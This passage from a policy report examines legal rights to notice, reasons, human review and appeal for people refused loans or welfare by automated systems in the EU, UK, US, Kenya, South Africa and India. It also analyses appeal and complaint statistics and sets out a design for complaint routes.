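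Kenya's rule suits phone lending better, at least on paper. Under section 35 of its Data Protection Act of 2019, an organisation that has made a solely automated decision with significant effects must notify the person in writing as soon as reasonably practicable. The person can then ask for a new decision that is not solely automated. A lender could give this notice by text message at almost no cost.

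American credit law, by contrast, applies regardless of how the lender reached its decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must normally notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving the complete application. The notice tells the applicant that a decision was made, which is the first thing she needs to know, but it does not have to mention software.

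The EU's AI Act will add a duty to tell people when an organisation uses certain high-risk systems to make, or help make, decisions about them. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act include scoring people's creditworthiness, except to detect financial fraud. They also include a public authority's use of AI to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. This duty was due to begin in August 2026. The Council adopted an amendment to the Act on 29 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026). Barczentewicz reports that it moved the obligations for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027.

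The AI Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. Australia's Robodebt scheme and South Africa's bank check both followed such rules, so similar systems would probably fall outside the Act. Article 22 of the GDPR could still apply to them.

### Reasons a person can use

An explanation can describe how a system works in general or why it refused a particular person. For years lawyers disagreed about how much explanation the GDPR required, since its text refers only to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice answered the question in February 2025, in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that assesses creditworthiness. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month after Dun & Bradstreet's software rated her a poor risk.

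The Court held that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data, in terms she could understand. Handing over a complicated formula would not be enough. A company might instead explain how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a borrower could learn that she would have qualified without an old debt on her record, so she would know to have it corrected if the debt belongs to somebody else.

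A company that claims the answer is a trade secret has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the secret against the person's rights. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling three months later and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation. This is progress for people who sue, but few would do so over a small loan.

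If the lender obeys the law, the applicant receives the American notice free and without having to sue. The lender must either give the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score is not enough. The lender has to name the factors that lowered the score, but doesn't have to explain how each one counted against her. For example, it can give "length of employment" as a reason without saying how long she would need to have been employed.

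British consumers generally have no right to reasons for a refused loan. Sargeant wants Britain to adopt a similar right to reasons that would apply whether a person or a machine made the decision. South Africa's National Credit Act already requires a lender to give the "dominant reason" for refusing credit if the consumer asks. The duty also applies when the lender offers a lower limit than requested, refuses to raise a limit or cuts an existing one. If the lender acted on a negative credit bureau report, it must name the bureau. Knowing the bureau's name would help someone trace a false debt through the chain of companies behind a phone loan, though only as far as the bureau.

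The EU is moving in the same direction for consumer credit, even while it debates loosening Article 22. Its revised Consumer Credit Directive gives consumers the right to a "clear and comprehensible explanation" when a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing. The directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, covers many very small loans that the previous one left out. The AI Act gives people a broader right, for benefits as well as credit, to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of a decision.

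### Reaching a human

A lender that relies on the contract or consent exception to Article 22 must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Benefits agencies usually rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law. That law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not explicitly require them to include human intervention. Its protection is therefore less definite in benefits cases, where a wrong decision can leave someone without food.

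African laws resemble the European model to different degrees. Nigeria's Data Protection Act of 2023 requires safeguards that let people obtain human intervention, express their views and contest the decision, as Nairametrics notes. Kenya's right to a new decision has a similar effect. Section 71 of South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act restricts solely automated decisions based on a profile of someone's creditworthiness, conduct or similar traits. If the decision concerns a contract and the person did not get what she asked for, the organisation must let her make representations and tell her enough about the underlying logic to do so. The section doesn't specify who must read these representations. A separate exception covers decisions under another law that protects people's interests. The litigation over South Africa's grant shows that appeals can depend heavily on what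 such a law allows an appellant to submit.

American constitutional law gives welfare recipients much stronger protection than it gives borrowers. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City residents challenged a procedure that let them object in writing before their welfare stopped but gave them a hearing only afterwards. The Supreme Court ruled that the hearing had to come first, because someone who is wrongly cut off may have nothing to live on while she waits, and must then spend her time finding food instead of fighting the decision.

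The Court also said what the hearing had to include:

- notice in good time, with reasons
- a chance to speak in person, since many recipients could not make their case well in writing
- a chance to present evidence and question hostile witnesses
- an impartial decision-maker who had not made the decision under review
- a result based only on the law and the evidence at the hearing, with reasons

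In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before a state stops someone's welfare payments. It accepted that the state would sometimes keep paying people who were not entitled and never get the money back. The ruling covers people who already receive welfare, so it does not require a hearing before an agency refuses a new applicant. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court held that disability benefits could stop before a full hearing, after weighing what the person stood to lose, the risk of error and the burden on the government. Software that makes errors much more likely could shift that balance in claimants' favour.

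Nothing similar protects an American whom a lender refuses. She gets her reasons but has no general right to speak to anyone about them.

Federal bank regulators are working on how banks supervise their software. OCC (2026), a framework from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, helps the agency's examiners assess banks' use of AI, including in credit decisions. It calls the technology "Super Intelligence", following an October executive order. It suggests more direct human oversight where a failure would have worse consequences, but it applies mainly to systems that generate content or act on their own. Separate principles cover older kinds of scoring model. The framework gives applicants no new rights.

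### India's binding rules and its advice

Indian law gives people no general right against automated decisions. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 requires an organisation to keep personal data accurate and complete if it is likely to use them in a decision about someone, but the Act has no equivalent of Article 22 of the GDPR. Borrowers depend mostly on the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, for protection, and its documents differ greatly in legal force.

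The digital lending directions of 2025 are binding. They hold a bank or finance company responsible for the apps and service providers through which it lends, so a borrower does not have to work out which company made the mistake. The lender must assess whether the borrower can afford the loan and keep a record of the assessment. It may not raise a credit limit automatically unless the borrower has asked. It must also appoint an officer to handle complaints and publish the officer's contact details. The directions do not entitle a refused applicant to have a person reconsider her application. A separate code has long required banks to state in writing the main reasons for rejecting a loan.

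The Reserve Bank of India set up a committee on AI in December 2024. The committee's August 2025 report, *Report of the Committee to develop a Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of AI*, is purely advisory. It makes 26 recommendations for the financial sector and sets out seven principles, one of which is that AI should support human decision-making and defer to human judgment.

On 3 December 2026 the central bank issued guidance on managing the risks of both AI models and older statistical ones. Mint's *RBI makes bank boards accountable for AI model risks, allows more flexibility* quotes the statement that the framework is "in the nature of Guidance" and that "no implementation timeline is prescribed". Each lender's board is to approve a policy suited to the lender's size and to the risks of its models. In line with the governor's view that a bank cannot blame the vendor, the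 lender remains accountable for a model it buys, even if the supplier will not disclose how it works.

The guidance calls for human oversight of AI models, including those that make automated decisions. Staff should be able to override a model or shut it down, and should regularly review its results. Lenders should take steps to stop employees from relying on models blindly. They should not use models that harm consumers, and their complaint systems should handle grievances about models that affect customers. Mint says the flexibility given to lenders does not cover these safeguards. But the central bank declined to set uniform standards for human oversight, so each lender will largely decide what oversight is adequate.

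The June draft of the Reserve Bank of India's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026) went into more detail. It said that overseers should have enough expertise to challenge and override a model's output, and that lenders should consider the effects of automation bias and decision fatigue. Lenders should also review past overrides, incidents and near misses to improve their oversight. These are sensible responses to problems found in experiments. The draft would also have let customers dealing with an AI system switch to human assistance on request, though the person they reached might not have the power to reverse a refusal. It stated that binding directions prevail wherever the guidance conflicts with them.

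The final guidance defines a model more narrowly than the draft, which included decision rules and gave the example of a spreadsheet that sets loan prices. Kumari (2026), in *RBI eases third-party model validation norms, sets additional AI safeguards*, reports that the final text excludes fixed-rule systems that do not use statistical, economic, financial or analytical theories. Mint adds that lenders still need appropriate controls for such systems if they are important to the business. A rule that refuses everyone with two other loans could therefore fall outside the main guidance, although the refusal is just as automatic.

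News reports disagree about who must approve high-risk models. Kumari says a senior management committee will approve them, while EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026) names the board's risk committee, as the June draft did. Kumari's version seems more likely because it describes a change from the draft. If it is right, the people who approve a model will be closer to the people whose targets depend on it.

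### When a reviewer's part is real

Most laws that restrict "solely" automated decisions do not define "solely". European data protection authorities issued guidelines on the term in 2017. Under these guidelines, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If the reviewer routinely approves whatever the software produces, the decision still legally counts as solely automated.

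Two Dutch courts applied this idea to Uber before the recent fine and reached opposite results. Drivers whom Uber had removed for suspected fraud argued that software had dismissed them. Uber replied that members of a specialist team had looked at each case and had to agree. A district court accepted this in 2021. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it in 2023 because Uber had not shown what its staff had done or what they knew, and called their involvement little more than symbolic. The appeal court's approach is much better for the people affected, because a driver or borrower cannot see what happens inside a company, while the company can produce its files and its records of training and overrides.

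The Dutch authority used the same test in 2026. It concluded that Uber had closed accounts without meaningful human involvement, according to Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* (2026).

Under British statute, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The act leaves "meaningful" undefined, though ministers can clarify it through regulations. Sargeant warns that this vagueness gives companies a reason to add token reviewers for legal protection. The risk is real, but British companies have less to gain from doing this than European ones, since most automated decisions are now lawful in Britain anyway. A token reviewer would mainly let them avoid offering the safeguards required for solely automated decisions.

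California's definition is more precise. Its privacy rules on automated decisions, which apply from January 2027, treat a human as involved only if that person knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The rules cover lending in principle. But California's privacy law exempts much of the data that financial companies handle under federal law, and it does not bind public agencies, so the test may rarely apply to loans or benefits.

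The AI Act requires organisations to assign oversight of a high-risk system to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These people must be able to disregard the system's output. These requirements will apply even if a human makes the final decision.

Some of the systems described earlier are fairly easy to judge by these tests. The Allegheny call workers sometimes needed a supervisor's agreement, but they consulted other records and often departed from the tool's advice, so their involvement was plainly meaningful. The South African staff who handled complaints about the bank check would probably fail the tests, because they checked only the arithmetic.

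Britain's reviews of Universal Credit are harder to classify. An agent decides on payments, so that decision is not solely automated. Software alone may have chosen the claimant for review, but it is unclear whether that choice is a "decision" with significant enough effects. Arguably it is, because a claimant can lose her payments if she misses a deadline for evidence.

The rate at which reviewers agree with the software can be misleading evidence of how well they review its decisions. If the software is right 97% of the time, a perfect reviewer would agree with it in 97 of every 100 cases, and someone who accepted every decision would agree in all 100. A court that saw only these agreement rates could easily mistake one reviewer for the other. It would learn more from what reviewers did when the software was wrong and how long they spent on each file. None of these laws sets a minimum time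 per case or a maximum caseload.

### Rights that do not depend on who decided

The table compares the main rules for lending and benefits. Their biggest gap, covered in the last column, is that rules written for fully automated decisions may not apply if a person reviews the decision in name only.

| Place | Notice | Reasons | Access to a human | Can a nominal reviewer defeat the right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
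| EU, Article 22 | General notice when data are collected | The logic applied to the person's data, on request | Yes, under the contract and consent exceptions | Not if the authority or court looks at what the reviewer did |
| EU, consumer credit | Yes, if the lender refuses after automated processing | Yes, on request | Yes, including a review of the decision | No, because some automated processing is enough |
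| UK | Yes | General information, with no wider right to reasons for refused credit | Yes | Possibly, until someone defines "meaningful" |
| US, lending | Within 30 days | Specific principal reasons | No general right | No |
| US, welfare recipients | Before payments stop | Yes | Hearing before payments stop | No |
| South Africa | No specific duty in section 71 | Dominant reason for refused credit, on request | A chance to make representations | Yes for section 71, no for the credit reasons |
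| Kenya | In writing, after the decision | Information about the logic, under 2021 regulations | A new decision that is not solely automated | Possibly |
| India | No general duty about automated decisions | Main reasons from banks | No right to human review of a refusal | Not applicable |

Courts and lawmakers have responded to the gap in three ways. The Dutch approach is to examine what the reviewer did and make the organisation prove it. This works well in blatant cases, but it depends on people complaining first, and it took 171 complaints to start the case that led to the Uber fine.

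Under the SCHUFA ruling, if a lender's employee signs a refusal because a credit bureau's score was low, the bureau may already have made an automated decision when it produced the score, so the employee's signature does not remove the protection. The same reasoning might apply to a risk score that a benefits agency buys from a contractor. It is less obvious how it applies when one organisation both produces the score and makes the decision, though a court could treat the score in the same way.

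The simplest solution is to make the right independent of who decided. An American lender must give reasons for every refusal, so it can't avoid this duty by adding a nominal reviewer. Europe's consumer credit rules apply when the assessment "involves" automated processing, and the AI Act's right to an explanation applies to decisions based on a system's output. A welfare recipient is entitled to a hearing whether the proposal to stop her payments comes from software or an official. These rules also protect people from human prejudice, such as a loan officer's leniency towards men with weak applications.

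Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, consider retaining overall accountability more important than having a person review each decision. This view agrees with much of the evidence on how poorly people supervise algorithms, and India's guidance similarly makes boards answerable. Holding a board responsible could get a faulty model withdrawn for thousands of customers at once, but it does less for a borrower with a false debt on her record, who still needs someone with the power to correct it and reopen her application.

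## What appeal and complaint records show

A right to challenge a decision helps only the people who use it and win. Tribunals, ombudsmen and insurers publish figures on how often people do, but they seldom know how many of the original decisions were wrong.

### Five sets of records

The most complete figures come from Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that cover many older Americans in place of the government's scheme. These plans usually require approval before expensive treatment. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) counts the decisions, refusals, appeals and reversals.

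British benefit claimants can appeal to an independent tribunal. It received 46,000 cases between April and June 2026, 55% more than a year earlier, according to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). In California, workers can appeal when the state refuses them unemployment benefits because of how they lost their jobs, for example by quitting or through misconduct. The California Unemployment Insurance Appeals Board's *Lower Authority Effect on Appellant Interest* (2025) lists the results of these appeals.

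India and Britain each have an ombudsman that handles complaints about credit and other financial services. India's takes complaints that a bank or lender has rejected or left unanswered for 30 days. Loans accounted for 118,004 complaints in the year to March 2026, up 36% (Asianet Newsable's *Complaints Against NBFCs Surge 43 Percent in RBI Ombudsman FY26 Data*). Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service covers insurance as well as credit.

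| Records | Decisions made | Challenges | Share that succeeded | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 52.8 million, including 4.1 million full or partial refusals | 11.5% of refusals | 80.7% | No figure for appeals |
| UK benefit tribunal, April–June 2026 | Not counted | 46,000 new appeals | 60% of those decided at a hearing | 37 weeks on average |
| California unemployment appeals about job loss, January–June 2025 | Not counted | 24,615 issues decided on workers' appeals | 49% | No figure |
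| India's banking ombudsman, 2025–26 | Not counted | 367,855 complaints | 48% of admissible complaints | Nearly half within 30 days, in an earlier count |
| UK Financial Ombudsman, April–June 2026 | Not counted | 53,600 new complaints | 26% | 51% within three months of the investigation starting |

The Indian success rate comes from Business Standard's *Banks account for 79% of RBI Ombudsman complaints; NBFC grievances rise*, and the time taken comes from Moneylife's *1.94 Lakh Banking Ombudsman Complaints, 0.44% Compensation Payout*.

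None of these records separates automated decisions from human ones. KFF notes that American insurers use AI to review some requests, but the data do not identify which. Most of the British appeals concern Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a disability benefit for which staff decide claims. The figures therefore show how well people can get decisions corrected in general, and are only indirect evidence about automated decisions.

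The success rates also measure different things. The British tribunal's 60% covers only the 20,000 appeals that reached a hearing. The tribunal closed another 11,000 without a hearing, so claimants won at a hearing in about 39% of all the appeals it closed.

A rate can also change because different people complain. The Financial Ombudsman Service upheld 26% of complaints in the latest quarter, or 30% excluding complaints about commission on car loans. Both figures cover the same quarter, so the gap does not reflect a change in lenders' conduct. Newer Medicare Advantage figures are also hard to compare with the old ones. Becker's *Where prior authorization stands — and where data still falls short* reports that in 2025 insurers refused 12% of requests and overturned 67% of the refusals that people appealed. But those figures come from a KFF analysis of 14 insurers, weighted by enrolment, so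 they do not show that refusals rose or that appeals became harder to win.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

The success rate of appeals depends on who appeals as well as on how many decisions were wrong, because people who appeal are not a random sample of those refused. Someone who knows she was entitled has more reason to appeal than someone who suspects the refusal was right, but she may also be too ill, busy or poor to do it.

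Suppose two agencies each refuse 1,000 people, and their appeal bodies never make a mistake. The first agency wrongly refuses 50 people, of whom 20 appeal, and 19 of the 950 people it correctly refused also appeal. Appellants win 20 of 39 cases, or 51%. The second agency wrongly refuses 400 people, but its appeal form is so difficult that only 5% of them appeal, as do 5% of the 600 people it correctly refused. Appellants win 20 of 50 cases, or 40%. The second agency makes eight times as many errors but has the lower reversal rate.

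American unemployment insurance is a rare case where appeal results can be compared with measured error rates, because the US Department of Labor also audits a random sample of refusals. Auditors reread the file, interview the people involved and collect new evidence. *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025) reports that 11% to 13% of refusals were wrong in 2023, depending on the type of refusal. The rate was 23% for California's refusals over how a job ended. Workers there won 49% of appeals on much the same question two years later, so using the appeal success rate as an error rate would roughly double the estimated share of wrong refusals.

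If the error rate stayed at 23% and the appeals board was always right, wrongly refused workers must have appealed about three times as often as correctly refused ones, which would be encouraging. The estimate is rough, though. The audit covered only 136 Californian cases of this type, so the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 30%. A worker may also win by bringing evidence that the agency never had.

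Without an audit, appeal records provide very little information about refusals that nobody challenged. Medicare Advantage insurers reversed about 9% of all their refusals on appeal and confirmed about 2%. The other 88.5% were never appealed. The share of refusals that were wrong could therefore be anywhere from 9%, if all the unappealed ones were correct, to 98%, if none were. Even the 9% may overstate insurers' mistakes, because some original requests lacked documents that the doctor supplied later.

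Differences between insurers' appeal results are also hard to interpret. Patients of Kaiser Foundation Health Plan appealed 1.6% of refusals and won 51% of those appeals, while the insurer Centene overturned 95.5% of appealed refusals. Centene may have made more mistakes, or it may have refused more requests over missing paperwork and approved them once the paperwork arrived.

### What a low success rate can mean

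A low success rate is just as ambiguous. For South Africa's grant, 99% of appeals fail, which could mean that the original decisions were accurate or that the appeal repeats the first check.

A US state can refuse unemployment benefits because its records show too little past pay. Some of these refusals are wrong because an employer underreported the worker's pay or wrongly treated the worker as self-employed. The American audits found that the agencies' normal procedures could not have detected 45% of all wrong refusals over past pay, or 73% in Georgia. An appeal that only rechecked the same wage records would therefore uphold many of these wrong refusals. A worker with payslips could expose the errors if the reviewer were allowed to consider them.

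An appeal body may also be limited to too narrow a question. India's ombudsman can reject a complaint if the lender followed existing rules and practices, and it rejected 45% of admissible complaints in 2025–26, mainly because it found no fault in the service. Those rejections may be correct under the scheme, but a borrower who complains that the lender's rule is unreasonable could lose even when she has a good point.

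To interpret a low rate, readers need to know whether the reviewer could consider new evidence and depart from the rule. Ideally, they would also know what an independent audit of the same decisions found.

### How errors drop out before anyone corrects them

A person has to get through several steps before a wrong decision is corrected. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 1,000 people. Of these, 80% receive a notice, 50% of those understand it, 30% of those complain, and 60% of those win:

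1,000 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 72

The lender corrects only about 7% of its errors, although most people who complain win. Its complaints department would hear from only 120 of the 1,000 people wrongly refused and would not know about the rest.

Because the rates at each step multiply, a gain of ten percentage points increases corrections most at the step with the lowest rate. Raising the share of people who complain from 30% to 40% increases corrections by a third, while raising the share who receive a notice from 80% to 90% increases them by an eighth.

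Cost can change the order. Suppose the lender also correctly refused 9,000 people, who receive and understand notices at the same rates, and that 10% of those who understand them complain. Each complaint costs $5 to review. The lender has four options:

- Send everyone a second text message, for 2 cents each, so that 90% receive a notice.
- Rewrite and test the notice, for $1,000, so that 60% understand it.
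- Let people complain by replying to the text, which adds ten percentage points to the share who complain in both groups.
- Spend $7 on each review instead of $5, so that 70% of wrongly refused people who complain win.

| Step improved | Errors corrected, out of 1,000 | Extra cost | Cost per extra correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | – | – |
| Receiving the notice | 81 | $500 | $56 |
| Understanding it | 86 | $1,480 | $103 |
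| Complaining | 96 | $2,000 | $83 |
| Winning | 84 | $960 | $80 |

The extra costs include reviewing the additional complaints. Making it easier to complain corrects the most errors, but each correction costs more than with a second text message, because most of the new complaints come from people whom the lender refused correctly. If twice as many of those people complained, the cost would rise to $158 per extra correction. The rewritten notice looks expensive only because its entire one-time cost is counted here. For the next 10,000 refusals, it would cost $33 per extra correction, the lowest of the four options.

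Doing all four would correct 151 errors, more than twice as many as before but still only 15%. These numbers are invented, and a lender would need its own. It can measure most of them by checking which messages arrived, asking a few recipients what the notice meant and auditing a sample of refusals.

India's ombudsman publishes figures for some of the steps from complaint to redress, but not for the errors that come before a complaint. According to the Reserve Bank of India's *Annual Report of Ombudsman Scheme, 2024-25* (2025), people sent in 1,334,244 complaints that year. A central office closed 776,336 of them as inadmissible, and the website automatically closed another 245,459. The ombudsman's regional offices then ruled out more, closed 180,621 as admissible, and settled 93,752 of those admissible complaints in the complainant's favour, or about 7% of all complaints received.

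This resembles the invented result only by coincidence, and it understates how many people got help. Almost half of the complaints that the central office closed came from people who had not yet complained to their lender, and some lenders probably fixed the problem once they received the complaint. Other complaints were duplicates or belonged with another authority. But the success rate of around half that newspapers report leaves out more than a million complaints. The automatic closures are also automated decisions, and people who complain about software may reasonably give up when software closes their complaint.

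Some people go unpaid even after a refusal is found to be wrong. Unemployed Americans who appeal have to keep filing a claim every week while they wait for a decision. O'Rourke explains that a worker who does not know this can win and receive nothing for the weeks she missed. In some categories, Georgia could not pay more than a quarter of the claims that auditors found it had wrongly refused, probably because its rules made the decisions final.

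By the time auditors finished reviewing the errors, states nationwide had corrected 13% of wrong refusals over past pay and only 2% of those over how a job ended. Later appeals will have corrected some of the rest. In half of the wrong refusals over how a job ended, the agency had identified the issue and then taken the wrong action, so more information alone would not have been enough.

### Why people do not complain

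Complaint records cover only people who complained, so evidence about everyone else has to come from surveys and from gaps in the records. This evidence is much more limited than the statistics on outcomes.

Many borrowers do not know where to complain, because several companies may be involved in one loan. The World Bank points out that each company may have its own complaints system or none, so people may not complain, may complain to the wrong company or may have their complaint dismissed on a technicality. This expert assessment does not measure how often each problem occurs, but the Indian figures support it, since many complaints had gone to the wrong place or been filed too early.

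Complaint numbers also depend on how easily people can complain. About 91% of the complaints that reached India's regional ombudsman offices came through the website or by email, and only 10% came from rural areas. The offices received 35.1 complaints per 100,000 accounts in the city of Chandigarh and 1.5 in the north-eastern state of Mizoram. Better banking in Mizoram is unlikely to explain all of this 23-fold difference. The Reserve Bank surveyed people about the low number of rural complaints and found regional differences in awareness and in how lenders handled grievances, though its annual report gives no figures.

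Someone who has a phone may still struggle with the language. About 7% of the calls that went beyond the recorded menu on the ombudsman's helpline were in English, 70% were in Hindi and 23% were in ten regional languages. A refusal notice in English would be of little use to many of these callers. Unemployed Americans also find official questionnaires confusing, according to O'Rourke, and this causes some of the wrong refusals. People who could not follow the first form are unlikely to find an appeal form easier.

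**Time** is a particular problem for benefits. A British claimant must first ask the department to reconsider, which takes 79 days on average for PIP. With the tribunal's wait in early 2026 added, the total is about 11 months (Benefits and Work's *Appeal waiting times rise to eight months as backlog builds*). Social security appeals took 18 weeks at the start of 2013, around half as long as now (IFS's *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?*). At the end of June 2026, 129,000 appeals were waiting. A claimant who finds work, moves or runs out of energy during those months may drop a good case.

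It can be sensible not to complain about a small loan, because recovering a wrong fee of 50 cents isn't worth an afternoon and a bus fare. But a lender that charges that fee to 100,000 customers takes $50,000 from them, and its records may show few complaints. Complaints are also expensive for an ombudsman to handle. In India, each one cost the ombudsman's regional offices an average of ₹1,582 (about $19), roughly four times the average M-Shwari loan, though the complainant pays none of this.

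Paid helpers can make small complaints worthwhile by bringing many at once. In Britain, professional representatives brought 13,200 complaints about irresponsible or unaffordable lending in the last three months of 2024 and 4,800 a year later, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FOS Publishes Q3 2025/26 Complaints Data Showing Decline In Case Levels*. Some of the missing complaints may have been weak, and others may have come from people who would never have complained alone, so the drop of almost two-thirds does not show that unaffordable lending fell by as much.

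Of the reasons for not appealing or complaining, fear has the least evidence in these records. A claimant may worry that an appeal will prompt another investigation, and a borrower may worry that her only lender will refuse her next loan. Both worries are understandable, but none of the records measures how many people stay silent because of them.

### People the records miss

The largest gap in appeal and complaint records is people who were never told about a decision. A Kenyan who unknowingly inherits a defaulter's phone number looks the same in a lender's records as a satisfied customer, because neither complains. Automated decisions that people aren't told about therefore tend to produce few complaints, and an organisation that uses complaints to judge its software may conclude that the worst systems are working well.

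Records also leave out products that a complaint body does not cover. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service began accepting complaints about buy-now-pay-later loans only on 15 July 2026, so its figures up to June cannot show whether those lenders had treated people badly.

Random audits find errors that nobody appealed, which makes them much better than complaint counts for estimating error rates. But they cover only cases that received a decision. The American unemployment audits draw their sample from "formal, documented denial decisions", according to OMB.report's *1205-0245 Supporting Statement Part B*. Workers who gave up halfway through the online form, or whose claims never received a decision, appear in neither the audit nor the appeal figures. To find them, the agency would have to look through its unfinished applications and call some of the people who started them.

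## How to build a complaint route for automated decisions

Redress is the process of complaining about a decision, having it re-examined and having the harm put right. *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms* (Pi and Proctor, 2025) divides this process into four steps: discovering that software caused a harm, choosing where to complain, gathering evidence, and responding to the result. The harmed person usually has to do all four. A better route gives most of this work to the organisation that made the decision, because it already holds the records.

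Few complaint routes of this kind exist for small loans. Only 11 of the 160 consumer-protection initiatives that Izaguirre and colleagues catalogued dealt with harm that had already happened. Some of the steps below therefore come from public services, and a few have no good working example yet.

Two invented cases show how the route would work. Grace sells vegetables in Nairobi and applies by phone for a $50 loan. Software refuses her because a credit bureau lists an unpaid $4 debt that a thief ran up in her name. Thandi lives in Durban and receives South Africa's R370 grant. Her sister sends her R900 to buy a nephew's school uniform, and a check of her bank account stops the grant because more than R624 has come in.

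### A notice with the deciding facts

Grace's lender should text her as soon as the software refuses her: "Our software refused your loan because of an unpaid $4 debt to this lender, opened in March. If it isn't yours, reply 1 or call free." The message should also name the lender and include a reference number. Thandi needs the date and amount of the deposit so she knows what to explain.

Mentioning the software lets people know that probably nobody has looked at their circumstances. People cannot object to a system they do not know about. Pittsburgh began using software to predict crime in February 2017, but residents learned of it only in October 2018, from a paper by university researchers.

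Borrowers need the same notice when a lender cuts their credit limit. American lenders must already make disclosures when they do this, according to FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026).

Lenders and agencies should test the wording on the people who will receive it. In focus groups for an experiment in Kenya, people struggled with decimals, so the researchers wrote "3 Ksh per 10 text messages" instead of 0.3 shillings per message (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, 2026).

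### Complaining without a smartphone

The World Bank recommends that lenders provide a free phone line, accept spoken complaints and pass misdirected ones to the right place. Grace can reply to the text or call. The lender should also accept complaints from phone numbers other than the one on the account, since a victim of identity theft may never have had that number.

India's central public grievance system, CPGRAMS, shows that a government can offer several complaint channels on a large scale. People can complain online, through an app, by post or at any of more than 500,000 local service centres, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Centralised Public Grievance Redress and Monitoring System (CPGRAMS)* (2026). DARPG (2026), the department that runs the system, reports that the centres handled 9,475 of the 220,909 complaints received in July 2026, or about 4%. Most people may prefer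 the other channels, or many who need a centre may not know they can use one.

When Thandi goes to the agency's local office, an employee should be able to file her complaint while she is there. Sending her to a kiosk to fill in the same online form would not help much.

### Stopping the harm during the review

The agency should keep paying Thandi until a reviewer decides, much as *Goldberg v. Kelly* requires for Americans already on welfare.

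Suppose 1,000 people complain in a month and 400 of them were entitled to the grant. If the agency pays everyone during a review of up to a month, it spends R222,000 on the 600 who weren't entitled to it. If it doesn't, the other 400 have to wait for R148,000. The agency can recover some of the R222,000 in small instalments, but a late payment can't make up for the meals Thandi missed. To discourage people from complaining just to get another payment, the agency could allow only one automatic pause for each deposit.

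Grace has no payment to protect, but the $4 debt is still harming her. The lender that reported it should stop collecting it and stop adding fees, and the credit bureau should mark it as disputed so that other lenders disregard it. Some people would dispute genuine debts to borrow elsewhere. Limiting the hold to ten days, and allowing a second hold only if there is new evidence, would discourage this.

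### A reviewer who can reverse the decision

The reviewer should be someone who did not make the original decision, and must be able to consider new evidence and change the result. Grace's reviewer asks the reporting lender for the documents used to open the account, and the photograph in them shows a different woman. Thandi's reviewer reads the sister's message, looks at the shop receipt and decides that the R900 was not income. To do that, the reviewer needs permission to make an exception to the deposit rule.

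A deadline prevents an organisation from defeating a complaint by leaving it unanswered. CPGRAMS, India's public grievance portal, gives officials 21 days to deal with a complaint. A dissatisfied person can then appeal to a separate authority, which has another 30 days. In 2025 central government bodies closed 82.1% of complaints on time and took 15 days on average, according to Rediff's *Over 1 Crore Public Grievances Received in Five Years* (2026).

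But an official can meet a deadline without solving the problem. According to DARPG's figures, the Ministry of Power closed 1,475 complaints on time in July 2026, but only 153 of them with a report of the action taken. Some of the others may have been matters for another authority. The department's analysis, described in Tech Observer's *CPGRAMS data* (2026), also found that officials had closed some complaints about tax refunds before the money arrived. The deadline should therefore be for making the payment or correcting the record, not for closing the file.

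A complaint deadline can be too long even when officials meet it. India gives digital lenders 30 days to resolve a complaint, which is longer than the typical 28-day phone loan in Nigeria. Grace needs to buy vegetables this week, so her lender should answer within two working days. If an organisation misses its deadline, the outcome should favour the person who complained. Thandi's grant should continue, and the bureau should keep ignoring Grace's disputed debt.

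The reviewer should then give written reasons, even if only in two or three sentences, covering the evidence considered, the result and where to go next. Pi and Proctor cite the Apple Card. Some customers suspected gender bias in its credit limits, and one complaint was that "no appeal worked". A specific answer would at least have given customers something to check or dispute.

### Repairing records held by others

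Grace's lender can approve her now, but the false debt still has to come off every record and score it reached. The company that first received Grace's complaint should keep the case open until each company with the debt on record has confirmed the correction. If it only forwarded the complaint, Grace would have to find out which company had failed to act.

A Finnish case shows that an outside authority can order this kind of repair. Police had used Clearview AI's facial recognition software to identify possible victims of child sexual abuse, without proper privacy safeguards. The data protection ombudsman ordered that the victims be told and that Clearview erase their data. The order therefore covered records held by a private company, although the police had caused the problem.

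### An outside ombudsman and the cost of small claims

If the internal review fails, Grace and Thandi should be able to go to an outside ombudsman with the power to see the organisation's records and order a correction.

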